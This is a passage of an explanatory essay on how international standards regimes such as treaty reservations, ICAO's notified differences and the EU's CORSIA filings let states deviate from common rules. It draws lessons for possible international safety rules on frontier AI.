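# How International Standards Regimes Handle National Deviations, and What That Implies for AI Safety

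## How a state can depart from a common international rule

An international standards regime is a treaty or international body that sets common technical or safety rules, which states apply through their own national law. Such regimes cover the design of passenger aircraft, the brakes and lamps of cars, lifeboats on ships, the reporting of disease outbreaks, catches of whales and fish, and the safety of traded food. Few require complete uniformity, and a state that cannot or will not follow a rule can often lawfully depart from it and remain a member. Some regimes also oblige states to accept approvals issued by another state's authorities.

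A deviation is any national rule or practice that departs from the common rule, whether it is stricter, laxer or just different. Aviation and shipping officials have faced the problem for decades of how much and what kind of deviation a regime can allow before the common rule stops being common. Common safety rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would raise the same problem.

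### Why regimes allow deviations at all

Some treaties let states exclude particular provisions, mostly because some states would otherwise stay out. The Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994) accepts that a state which has trouble guaranteeing every right in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty the committee monitors, may still take on most of them if it can set a few aside. The International Court of Justice's *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951) identifies majority voting as a further cause, since some states that are outvoted on part of a treaty's text can join only if they may exclude that part.

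The same reasoning appears in proposals for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than they do in other fields, and so to prefer agreements with a plausible way out. On this view, an agreement that gives a government too little flexibility makes an outright violation more likely.

Conditions also differ from country to country. A rule on clearing ice from runways is of little use in Singapore. A poor country may not have the laboratory needed to follow a testing rule. Voters in a rich country may be unwilling to give up a stricter rule they already have.

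By November 1994, 46 of the Covenant's 127 parties had entered a total of 150 reservations, and the Human Rights Committee feared that their number and scope would weaken respect for the Covenant as a whole. It worried most about sweeping reservations that cancel every duty requiring a change in national law. A state that joins on those terms becomes a full party but promises only to keep doing what it already does, so the common rule does not change its conduct.

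### The routes

States have eight main ways to depart from a common rule or to allow another state's departure. In the table, the withdrawal and non-compliance examples come from Finke. The fishing, ferry, cheese and headlamp examples are invented.

| Route | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | On joining a treaty, a state excludes or changes the effect of some provision for itself | A state joins the Genocide Convention but excludes Article IX, which sends disputes to the International Court of Justice |
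| Objection | A state escapes a newly adopted binding rule by objecting within a deadline | A fishing state objects to a lower catch limit and keeps to the old one |
| Notified difference | A state reports its deviation to the regime and remains a full member | Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, states tell the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) where their practice differs from its standards |
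| Exemption | An authority excuses a particular product, operator or class of operators from a rule | A maritime authority excuses a ferry that never leaves a sheltered bay from carrying ocean lifeboats |
| Equivalence | States accept that a different national measure achieves the same result | An importing country accepts cheese from a different heat treatment that kills the same bacteria |
| Mutual recognition | States undertake to accept each other's approvals without repeating the tests | A headlamp that passes in one country goes on sale in another with no second test |
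| Withdrawal | A state leaves the treaty altogether | The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 |
| Non-compliance | A state stays in and simply does not do what the rule requires | By September 2025 only 57 of 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had filed climate plans due that February |

Regimes combine these routes, and some treaties also include their own options. For example, the Council of Europe's AI convention lets each party decide how to cover private companies.

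Non-compliance is the only route that is a breach by definition, since a state that uses one of the others properly is acting within the law. A state cannot excuse a breach by citing its own legislation, under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for making, applying and ending treaties.

Mutual recognition spreads deviations across borders, although it is not itself a deviation. The home regulator is the authority that approves a product first, in the country where the product or its maker is based. If it applies the common rule loosely, every country that must accept its approvals also lets in products held to a looser standard.

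Ordinarily, under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that join the amending agreement, so a government that does nothing stays under the old rule. This is awkward for technical rules that need frequent updates. Some regimes therefore use tacit acceptance, a procedure by which an amendment binds every state that does not object in time, so a state that wants to stay out must object.

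A state can also withdraw from a treaty. Unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise, Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw only from the whole treaty, so a government that dislikes one clause must give up all the others. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Most of the arms control treaties that Finke surveyed do have an exit clause. Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets a party leave on three months' notice if it cites extraordinary events. Even with an exit clause, states can disagree about whether a party has left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise it.

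### The default law of reservations

Reservations have the most developed law of these routes. Articles 19 to 23 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* govern them unless a treaty sets its own rules. Article 2 defines a reservation as any unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", by which a state, on joining a treaty, purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. A statement that meets this definition is a reservation even if the state calls it a "declaration" or an "understanding".

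Lawyers used to treat a treaty much like a contract. A reservation changed the bargain, so it had no effect unless every other party accepted it. The League of Nations followed this practice from 1927, and the UN Secretary-General continued it. The American states had a looser practice, under which a reserving state could become a party even if others objected. After the Soviet Union and others attached reservations to the Genocide Convention of 1948 and some states objected, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in November 1950 whether a state could be a party when some of the other parties accepted its reservation and others refused.

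The Court answered on 28 May 1951, by seven votes to five. The majority reasoned from the purpose of the Convention. The General Assembly had wanted as many states as possible to join, so it could hardly have meant one objection to a minor reservation to shut a state out. But it also could not have meant to sacrifice the Convention's substance to "a vain desire to secure as many participants as possible". The majority therefore held that a reserving state can be a party if and only if its reservation is compatible with the object and purpose of the treaty.

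The majority held that each state applies the test for itself, so one party may regard a reserving state as a fellow party while another does not. The majority conceded that this had real disadvantages, but relied heavily on the parties' common duty to judge by compatibility and their wish to keep at least the essentials intact.

The judges confined their answer to the Genocide Convention, but the Vienna rules apply it to treaties generally. Under Article 19, a state may enter a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only certain other reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The text doesn't define "object and purpose." Four decades later, the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, defined incompatibility in its *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). A reservation is incompatible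 if it affects an essential element of the treaty, one necessary to its general tenor, in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing.

This leaves states a lot of room. The same guide does not treat a refusal of dispute settlement as incompatible in itself, unless the clause is essential to the treaty's reason for existing or the treaty's purpose is to set up a dispute settlement system. Many states joined the Genocide Convention without accepting Article IX. Becker argues that their reservations cemented the optional nature of the Court's jurisdiction. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* (2025) replies that no one can say so without first studying state practice and the general law of treaties. Whichever view is right, a state can formally accept a prohibition in full while avoiding the court that would apply it.

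Under Article 20, a state accepts a reservation by not objecting within twelve months of being notified or by the date it agrees to be bound by the treaty, whichever is later. The reserving state's own consent to be bound takes effect once one other state accepts the reservation. An objection does not stop the treaty from applying between the two states unless the objecting state definitely says so.

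There are two exceptions. If few states negotiated the treaty and each joined on the condition that all would apply it in full, every party must accept the reservation. If the treaty founds an international organisation, the competent organ of that organisation must accept the reservation, and the International Law Commission interprets this to mean that silence does not count as acceptance. Neither exception applies if the treaty sets a different rule for reservations.

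A reservation that fails the object-and-purpose test is invalid even if no other party objects. Under the guide, the other parties, courts and tribunals with jurisdiction, and monitoring bodies can assess whether a reservation fails. A monitoring body's findings carry no more legal weight than the document that contains them. If no party complains and no court has jurisdiction, an incompatible reservation can remain in place for decades. The International Law Commission described the treaty rules as too general to guide what states do.

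**Reciprocal effect.** Under Article 21, a reservation changes a treaty's obligations equally for the reserving state and any state that accepts the reservation, but only in their dealings with each other. Suppose a treaty lets every party's inspectors board every other party's ships. If State A reserves against that clause and State B accepts the reservation, each may turn away the other's inspectors. Nothing changes between B and a third party, State C. A loses a right it might have valued, so it has some reason to hesitate before making the reservation.

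When a reservation excludes a clause outright, objecting to it has much the same effect as accepting it. If B objects to A's reservation but lets the treaty apply between them, the clause does not operate between the two states to the extent of the reservation, and each may still refuse the other's inspectors.

### Why reciprocity deters so little

Suppose the invented treaty instead required every party to keep dangerous viruses in sealed laboratories, and A made a reservation to that requirement. B would then have a reciprocal right to stop sealing its own laboratories as far as A is concerned. But B could not limit the danger to A, and its own people would be the first at risk. B would therefore keep its laboratories sealed, A would give up nothing, and reciprocity would no longer deter A from making the reservation.

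In 1951, the International Court of Justice observed that states have no interests of their own in a treaty like the Genocide Convention, only a common one, so it makes no sense to speak of a contractual balance between rights and duties. The International Law Commission concludes that when the nature of a duty rules out reciprocal application, the other parties remain fully bound by it despite one state's reservation.

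The Human Rights Committee went further and concluded that reciprocity between states has almost no place in human rights treaties. It also observed that because a reservation to such a treaty does not directly harm the other parties, they often see no legal interest in objecting, so their silence is poor evidence of approval. Under the twelve-month rule, that silence still counts as acceptance. The Committee's remedy was to decide for itself which reservations are unacceptable, disregard them, and hold the state to the full treaty.

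Safety rules fall somewhere between the two invented treaties. Some of the benefits they give a state are reciprocal, above all access to other countries' airports, harbours and markets, which those countries can withhold. But a state usually owes the duty to be careful to everyone.

### Five questions to ask of any deviation

Whether a deviation matters depends on facts that its legal label does not settle. Five questions bring them out.

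1. **Who deviates?** A country with three aircraft and a country that builds half the world's aircraft can file the same notice with very different results.
2. **In which direction?** A stricter national rule mainly burdens foreign firms and trade. A laxer one moves risk onto somebody.
3. **Can others see it?** Article 23 requires a state to put a reservation in writing and send it to the other parties. An exemption may exist only in a national file, and a state that quietly ignores a rule has every reason not to advertise the fact.
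4. **Who bears the harm?** It may fall on the deviating state's own residents, on foreigners who use its products, or on everyone.
5. **What may others do in response?** They may be able to object, demand an explanation, inspect, or turn the product away under a market-access condition, a rule that lets a state refuse foreign products or operators that fall short of the common standard. Against a material breach, Article 60 lets the other parties suspend the treaty by unanimous agreement, and lets a specially affected party suspend it between itself and the offender. For a safety rule, suspension has the same defect as reciprocity: it answers one lapse with permission for more.

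### When one state's laxity endangers everyone

The fourth question has had the most attention from economists, who study it as a problem of public goods, meaning goods whose benefit reaches everyone whether or not they paid. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual contributions need not simply add up. If member *i* contributes an amount xᵢ, the total X available to all may follow any of three rules:

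- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest of the xᵢ
- best shot: X = the largest of the xᵢ

In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) similarly sorts global problems into those that depend on a single best effort, those that depend on the states that contribute least, and "aggregate efforts", which depend on what all states do together. Eradicating a disease is a pure weakest-link case. According to *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis*, a single country that does not eliminate the disease is enough to prevent eradication. Cutting greenhouse gases is an aggregate problem, since a tonne saved has the same effect wherever it is saved.

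Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in the public good is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and larger under best shot. A member who contributes little under summation still benefits from the efforts of others, but under the weakest-link rule others cannot make up for that member's low effort, so the member loses the benefit too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play the three versions in a laboratory, moving in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

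This is only partly reassuring for international safety rules. The incentive works on a member that values the common good enough to pay for its own precautions, but not on a government that doubts the danger, cannot afford the precautions, or earns more from laxity than it expects to lose.

One such government can raise the risk for every state. Suppose ten states each run a facility with a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would harm all ten, and the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If one state relaxes its rules and its facility's risk rises to 10%, the joint risk becomes 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.90), or about 17.8%, which is nearly double the earlier danger to people in the other nine states, even though those states have changed nothing.

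The other nine states cannot fully offset the added risk by being more careful. Even if all nine cut their own risk to zero, the joint risk would still be 10%, higher than before the tenth state deviated.

This is not strictly Hirshleifer's minimum rule, because every facility adds to the total. When all ten states are equally careful, the problem is closer to an aggregate one. When one state's risk is far larger than the rest, it becomes a weakest-link problem in the looser sense that everyone's safety depends mostly on the least careful state. A regime can therefore appear tolerant and sturdy for years while deviations are small, then stop being either after a single large one.

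One state's deviation is easier to offset when the harm depends on the total of all states' contributions. If ten states each discharge 10 tonnes of a pollutant into a shared sea and one doubles its discharge, the total rises from 100 tonnes to 110, and the other nine can offset the increase by cutting a little over a tonne each. When the harm stays within the deviating state, the others have nothing to offset. If each accident in the first example had hurt only the country where it happened, residents of the lax state would face a 10% risk and everyone else would still face 1%.

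A shared safety rule for frontier AI might cap the computing power used to train a model, or restrict models that can copy themselves or carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Finke discusses both approaches. The rule might also require developers to test for such abilities before release, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents to other governments.

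## Civil aviation: notified differences from ICAO standards

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, has 193 member states and sets the technical rules for international flying under the Chicago Convention, which was signed in 1944 and came into force on 4 April 1947. The rules fill 19 annexes to the convention and cover subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness, accident investigation and aircraft noise. A member state may depart from nearly any rule by notifying ICAO, without needing permission.

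The annexes contain standards and recommended practices, which ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* (2013) distinguishes by how much uniformity matters. If states recognise uniform application as necessary for safety or regularity, the rule is a standard and they "will conform" to it. If uniformity is only desirable, the rule is a recommended practice and they "will endeavour to conform". The Convention requires states to report differences from standards but not from recommended practices, though ICAO urges them to report those too.

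### How a standard takes effect

Under Article 37 of the Convention, states agree to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" wherever uniformity would help air navigation. The ICAO Council, a body of 36 member states, adopts standards under Article 54(l). Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote, so 24 of the 36 must agree. ICAO then sends the text to every member. The standard takes effect after three months, or a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of members (97 of 193) register their disapproval first.

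This is a kind of tacit acceptance, but a state cannot exempt itself from the standard by disapproving, because its disapproval only counts toward the 97 needed to block the standard. A government that wants an exception must notify a difference under Article 38.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/714* (2026), on an amendment to Annex 13 (accident investigation), treats disapproval and difference as separate steps. The six EU countries then on the ICAO Council were to support the amendment, and afterwards all EU members were to register no disapproval and notify compliance. If EU law differed from the new standard when the standard began to apply, the European Commission had to draft a list of differences at least two months before ICAO's deadline.

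ICAO does not regulate airlines directly. A legal brief by Climate Focus (2026) explains that a standard binds an airline only once a state has written it into national law. A government can therefore vote for a standard at ICAO and never apply it domestically.

### What a state gains by notifying a difference

Under Article 38, a state must notify ICAO immediately if it finds it "impracticable to comply in all respects" with a standard or "deems it necessary" to have different rules. When the Council amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules must give notice or say what it plans to do within 60 days of the amendment's adoption. The Council must then tell every other member about the difference.

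Each state judges for itself whether a difference is necessary. Other members have no right to reject it, and Article 38 contains nothing like the object-and-purpose test that applies to treaty reservations. In a letter to its members, ICAO (2018) described standards as having "a conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference. Therefore, if two states have the same substandard practice and only one notifies it, that state is complying with the Convention while the other is in breach.

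Other states do not have to accept a difference just because a state has filed it. Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. If a state notifies ICAO that its licensing rules are laxer than the minimum, other states no longer have to honour the licences it issues under those rules.

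Articles 39 and 40 apply the same idea to individual aircraft and crew. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list every shortfall. A pilot's licence must likewise list any way the pilot falls short of the licensing standard. Aircraft and crew with listed shortfalls may fly abroad only with the permission of each state they enter. If a country licenses pilots with poorer eyesight than the standard allows, they can fly its domestic routes, where its own residents bear the added risk, but Kenya can refuse to let them fly to Nairobi.

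Article 33 also restrains states that would like to be stricter. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the type and barred foreign-registered DC-10s from American airspace, including aircraft that European authorities had cleared to fly. Foreign airlines sued. In *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981), a US appeals court held that the ban on the foreign aircraft violated Article 33, since a state may refuse another's certificate only if the requirements behind it fall below the ICAO minimum. A regulator's own doubts about the aircraft were not enough. (Relying on another authority's approval of an aircraft's design raises further problems, which the Boeing 737 MAX brought out.)

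A state keeps more freedom over its own airspace. Article 11 lets it apply its rules on operating and navigating aircraft to all visiting aircraft, as long as it does not discriminate by nationality. It can therefore require a foreign pilot to follow a stricter local procedure when approaching its airports, even though it cannot reject that pilot's licence for meeting only the ICAO minimum.

### Why states cannot differ over the high seas

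Article 12 makes one exception to this freedom. Over the high seas, the rules of the air are those established under the Convention. Annex 2 contains these rules and, according to its foreword, applies there "without exception". A state can notify a difference from Annex 2 only for its own airspace.

Over land, one government controls the airspace. If its rules differ from ICAO's, it can publish the differences, and visiting crews can look them up before departure. No government has that authority over the middle of the Atlantic. If national differences applied there, each aircraft would follow its own country's rules, and a crew would have to know another aircraft's nationality to predict what it would do.

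Under Annex 2, two aircraft approaching head-on each turn right, so they pass safely. If one state told its pilots to turn left, one of its aircraft and an aircraft following Annex 2 would turn toward the same side and could collide. A left-turn rule would be just as safe if everyone followed it, so a state's deviation can cause a collision even if its standards are not lax.

The exception covers only flight and manoeuvre, so a state may still notify differences on other subjects, such as crew training or equipment, that affect aircraft which later cross an ocean. The Convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, although Article 3 requires states, when regulating them, to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft.

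### The filing system and its categories

For decades states reported differences on paper, and ICAO printed them in supplements to the annexes. On 4 March 2011 the ICAO Council invited states to use an online alternative, the Electronic Filing of Differences system. According to Venezuela's *Development of Guidance Material for the Identification and Notification of Differences* (2013), the invitation did not cover the annexes on border formalities and security. ICAO meant the system to reduce duplicate work by letting a state report its compliance once for both the Convention and ICAO's safety audits.

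States sort their differences into three categories, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) takes from ICAO's manual:

- **Category A, more exacting.** The national rule asks for more than the ICAO rule, or adds an obligation on a matter within the annex's scope that no ICAO rule covers.
- **Category B, different in character.** The national rule works in another way, without necessarily adding an obligation.
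- **Category C, less protective or not fully implemented.** The national rule protects less than ICAO's, or the state has no rule on all or part of the matter.

The categories distinguish stricter national rules from laxer ones, which a bare notice of "difference" would not do, but each state chooses its own label. Category C is also broad enough to cover both a state that exempts a few sightseeing flights and a state that has never passed a law on the subject. States separately mark whether a difference is "significant", and Annex 15 requires them to publish significant differences in the national manual that pilots and airlines consult.

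### How well states reported in 2013

In a 2013 paper to the Assembly, the ICAO Council reported on a study of how states handle differences in practice. Based on its safety audits, ICAO judged the notification and publication of differences "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that did not meet their obligations had no effective procedure for identifying and reporting differences. Of all the states audited, 52% had no formal training programme for the staff involved.

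Some of the fault lay with the rules. ICAO had made many amendments in the previous five years, and national authorities struggled to check their own law against each one in time. Its guidance was inconsistent about what counted as a difference. Some provisions were ambiguous, and translation into a national language could add to the confusion. Officials found it even harder to tell whether they complied with newer standards that set a required result without prescribing a method.

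ICAO was also slow to pass on the differences that states did report. In some instances, it published them in its paper supplements an average of 22 months after an amendment began to apply, with delays ranging from 8 to 45 months. Its policy allowed an annex to be amended as often as once a year, so a supplement that late could concern rules the Council had already replaced. ICAO acknowledged that the delays may have discouraged states from reporting at all. The number of notified differences had also risen so much that its staff could not translate them all into its working languages.

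Nine years later, some states were still complaining about the pace and realism of new standards. The United States' *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation* (2022), which Thailand co-sponsored, argued that some standards had start dates that were never achievable worldwide. Its examples included equipment for tracking aircraft in distress and cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound. Before any airline could comply, manufacturers had to design and build the equipment, and regulators had to write rules for it. When a deadline is unrealistic, the number of differences states notify is a poor measure of how seriously they take safety.

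ICAO's audits cover oversight as well as reporting. Since 1999 ICAO has examined whether each member has the laws, inspectors and procedures needed to supervise aviation. A state's score is the share of applicable audit questions it answers satisfactorily. The world average was a little under 70% in the early 2020s, so the average state still lacked a sizeable part of a working oversight system. The score does not measure how many differences a state has filed or how often its aircraft crash.

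### The EU's differences from CORSIA

ICAO's Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) is a good case because the states involved have explained their positions at length. Although CORSIA is a climate measure, it is in an annex and follows the same law as the safety rules.

CORSIA makes airlines pay for part of the emissions from international flights by buying and cancelling offset units, each of which stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide cut or removed elsewhere. It covers a route only if the states at both ends take part. The European Commission's proposal gives the formula for what an airline owes in a year:

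offsetting requirement = the airline's emissions on covered routes × the sector's growth factor

The growth factor is the share of the sector's covered emissions above a baseline, currently set at 85% of the 2019 level. If those emissions were 100 million tonnes and the baseline were 85 million, the factor would be 0.15, and an airline that emitted 2 million tonnes would have to offset 300,000.

The EU already had its own carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, in which airlines must surrender an allowance for every tonne they emit on flights within Europe. In the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2090* (2025), member states agreed on the differences each would file with ICAO.

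| Subject | ICAO rule | EU rule | Label the EU chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights within the European Economic Area (EEA), or between it and Switzerland or the UK | Airlines cancel offset units | Airlines surrender carbon-market allowances instead | A, significant |
| Which offset units count | Any unit that ICAO has approved | The unit must also come from a party to the Paris Agreement that takes part in CORSIA offsetting | A, significant |
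| Measuring fuel | Larger airlines choose among five methods, and may use an estimation tool for flights with no offsetting duty | Airlines above a lower size threshold use one of two methods, for all reported flights | A, not significant |
| Flights exempt from monitoring | State, military, humanitarian, medical and firefighting flights | Also flights under visual flight rules, research and test flights, and subsidised public-service routes | C, not significant |

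The rules on offset units and fuel measurement are clearly stricter than ICAO's. The extra exemptions make the rules laxer, but only for minor kinds of flight. The first difference matters most and is harder to classify as stricter or laxer.

The Commission argued that the EU carbon market is tougher than CORSIA. In 2022, flights within the market's scope emitted 49.1 million tonnes. Airlines received free allowances for 23.1 million and had to pay for the remaining 26 million. By the Commission's modelling, CORSIA would have required offsets for only about 5 million tonnes on the same routes in 2024. The gap was due to grow as free allowances ended in 2026.

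The Air Transport Action Group (ATAG 2026), an industry coalition, described the same filing as "exempting intra-EU flights from CORSIA" and urged EU members to apply the scheme to all international flights. That description is also accurate, because the EU had replaced the common scheme on some of the world's busiest international routes, regardless of the carbon price there. The Commission's draft had stated openly that these flights "are not subject to offsetting requirements", but the version ministers adopted states that surrendering allowances ensures compliance with those requirements. That is a claim of equivalence, although it was filed under the heading for stricter rules.

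None of the adopted differences fell into Category B, but the Commission's draft included one. CORSIA requires both the airline and the independent firm that checks its figures to send the emissions report to the state. Under EU rules only the airline sends it. The Commission called this equivalent, which is debatable, because a second copy sent directly by the independent firm would show whether the airline had altered the report.

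The Commission proposed twelve differences for immediate filing, but the Council of the EU adopted only four. The omitted items included an earlier reporting deadline and separate reports for subsidiaries. If EU institutions with expert legal staff could disagree this much about what to notify, it is unsurprising that small aviation authorities have trouble. The decision gave members until December 2025 to file, nearly two years after the revised CORSIA standards began to apply on 1 January 2024, although notices from 2018 covering the first edition were still in place.

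The EU did protect the scheme's shared growth factor, which helps determine what airlines in other countries owe. Its members still report emissions from their exempted flights to ICAO, so the exemption does not change that factor.

### When the stricter rule reached other countries' routes

EU law required the Commission to assess by 1 July 2026 whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA enough. If not, the Commission would have to propose extending the EU carbon market, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's analysis, *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. On 17 July the Commission proposed that, from 2029, the market also cover flights between Europe and destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. Lecca (2026) reported in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* that this area includes Istanbul and Dubai but excludes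 the United States and China. The Commission had earlier faced opposition to covering all departing international flights.

ICAO objected the same day. It warned of double charging and of damage to the only global measure of its kind, but recognised the EU's past support for CORSIA. In a discussion paper, India defended uniform application of the CORSIA standards and called on regional authorities to respect collective decisions. *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (airliners.de, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and Qatar opposed the extension at an ICAO meeting in November 2026.

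This dispute is about an EU rule that is stricter than the international standard. The EU's carbon market had covered flights inside Europe for years, and ICAO's statement objected only to the wider scope. Other governments minded much more once the rule would apply to routes their own airlines depend on. The 5,000-kilometre limit also suggests that the Commission considered which governments could push back hardest, though it may have had other reasons for that limit.

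### Reservations, disapprovals and differences

China, India and Russia opposed CORSIA in another way, by entering reservations to the ICAO Assembly's 2019 resolution on the scheme. Members reaffirmed CORSIA at that Assembly by 92 votes to 25, with 10 abstentions, according to The Daily Star's *Civil aviation aims for long-term CO2 cuts*. China had supported the plan in 2016 but now argued, with Russia, that it would unfairly penalise developing countries by raising their costs, the South China Morning Post reported. ICAO's *Summary Listing of Reservations to Resolutions A40-18 and A40-19* records that Russia reserved its position on the whole text of the CORSIA resolution, China on the title, five paragraphs of the preamble and most of the operative part, and India on two paragraphs of the preamble and eight operative ones.

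These concerned an Assembly resolution, which is a political decision by ICAO's members, so they were neither reservations to a treaty nor differences under Article 38. CORSIA's standards bind states because the ICAO Council adopted them as part of Annex 16 and no majority of states disapproved.

| Act | What the state is responding to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation to an Assembly resolution | A political decision by the members | Puts disagreement on record and leaves the state's duties under the annex unchanged |
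| Disapproval under Article 90 | A standard that the Council has adopted but that has not taken effect | Counts towards the majority needed to block the standard for everyone |
| Difference under Article 38 | A standard that the state does not fully follow | Releases that state from the standard, to the extent of the difference |

In its 2018 letter accompanying the first CORSIA standards, ICAO told states that registering a disapproval does not count as notifying a difference, which requires a separate statement. The same must be true of a speech or reservation at the Assembly. Russia could therefore reject the entire 2019 resolution and still have to notify ICAO under Article 38 of any CORSIA standard it did not follow. The reservations alone do not show whether any of the three countries filed such a notice.

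For several years the question mattered little in practice, because offsetting was voluntary until the end of 2026 and all three stayed out. From 2027 the standards also cover states with a large share of international air traffic, including all three. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) counts 134 participating states for 2027, up from 88 in 2021. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, expects the scheme to cover about 85% of global emissions from 2027, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026).

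Open opposition had faded by the 2025 Assembly. ICAO (2025) reported that no state filed a reservation to the new climate and CORSIA resolutions there, and ATAG noted a much more open statement from China. But ICAO's committee report shows that China asked the same Assembly to revise the baseline, and GreenAir News had reported beforehand that China did not want the 2027 phase read as a binding deadline. A government that files no reservation can still notify a difference later or fail to apply the standard, so whether Chinese, Indian and Russian airlines cancel the units they owe will be better evidence of acceptance than the lack of reservations.

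### Who enforces the minimum

ICAO can audit a state and publish a "significant safety concern" about it, but it cannot ground the state's airlines. Other governments can keep those airlines out of their own territory, because Article 6 of the Convention requires a scheduled international service to have permission from every state it flies into. The ability to refuse permission gives a country with a large market leverage.

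The United States began using this power systematically in 1992. Two years earlier a Colombian airliner, Avianca Flight 52, had run out of fuel near New York, and 73 people died. In the resulting International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, the FAA judges foreign aviation authorities, rather than individual airlines, against ICAO standards on crew licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1, and the rest are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may usually continue their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but they may not add new ones, and US airlines may not sell seats on these airlines' flights under a shared code.

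Mexico spent more than two years in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023. Thailand spent more than nine. In June 2015 ICAO published a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and put its international airlines through certification again. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

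The European Union goes further by banning or restricting airlines, which it has named in a published air safety list since 2006 under Regulation 2111/2005. It can list a single airline or every airline that a particular authority supervises. In July 2007, after two fatal crashes in Indonesia that year, it banned all Indonesian airlines. It lifted the ban for the first few in 2009 and for the last in June 2018. Indonesia's ICAO audit score was still only about 45% in 2014 but rose to about 80% by 2017. The ban may well have helped push Indonesia to reform, but if so, it took most of a decade to work.

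A threat to deny access also stops working once a state has lost that access. In April 2022 the EU put 21 Russian airlines on its air safety list because the Russian authority had let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. But the EU had closed its airspace to Russian airlines about six weeks earlier, after the invasion of Ukraine, so the listing did not reduce their flights to Europe.

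### Did notification alone produce compliance?

The regime's history suggests that self-reporting was unreliable. For almost half a century, ICAO relied mainly on states to report their own shortcomings. When American inspectors began visiting foreign aviation authorities in the 1990s, they found many that fell below minimum standards. ICAO began its own compulsory audits in 1999, and by 2013 those audits were finding that states did not report their differences properly.

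ICAO describes the main purpose of notification as making everyone in aviation aware of national rules that differ from the common ones. A pilot who knows that a country uses an unusual procedure can prepare for it, and the procedure may be safe. Notification can serve this purpose even if no government changes its law, so it would be unfair to judge it only by whether it makes states comply. But ICAO has to publish the information in time, and in 2013 it often failed to do so.

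ICAO has also argued that publicity makes states take more responsibility for either complying or filing. But in the same 2013 paper it proposed a safeguard against misuse of the published information, and states do take a risk by filing some differences. Under Article 33, a government that files a serious Category C difference gives other states a reason to reject its certificates, while one that files a Category A difference does not. The threat of rejection, which gives the minimum standard its force, therefore discourages governments from honestly reporting the differences that other countries most need to know about. Audits help because inspectors can find a shortfall that the state has not admitted.

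Some states fall short because they lack staff and money, and for them help may matter more than pressure. Reporting under CORSIA is the clearest example. ICAO paired 16 states that could offer training with 125 that had asked for it, and states went on to report 99% of global emissions for 2024, which ICAO credits to the training. The figure is weighted by emissions, though, so a fair number of small countries could have missed the deadline without lowering it much. Cancelling offset units will be a harder test because it costs far more than reporting.

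Market access, audits and training all operated over the same years as safer aircraft and airlines' own inspections, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Thailand's government overhauled its aviation authority only after ICAO's public warning, when its airlines risked losing access to foreign markets. A country whose airlines fly only at home faces much less of this pressure, and its own passengers bear the risk.

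## The Boeing 737 MAX: relying on another regulator's approval

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention covers foreign-registered aircraft that visit a country. But when a country's own airline buys an aircraft designed abroad, the national authority must itself certify the aircraft, so it has to decide how much of the foreign regulator's work to repeat.

The home regulator approves the whole design of a new model by issuing a type certificate. Other authorities then validate the design by reviewing the home regulator's decisions and issuing their own certificates. Repeating the home regulator's full review would take years and many specialist engineers, so countries with large aircraft industries have made bilateral agreements to avoid most of that work.

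### Which parts the importing authority examines again

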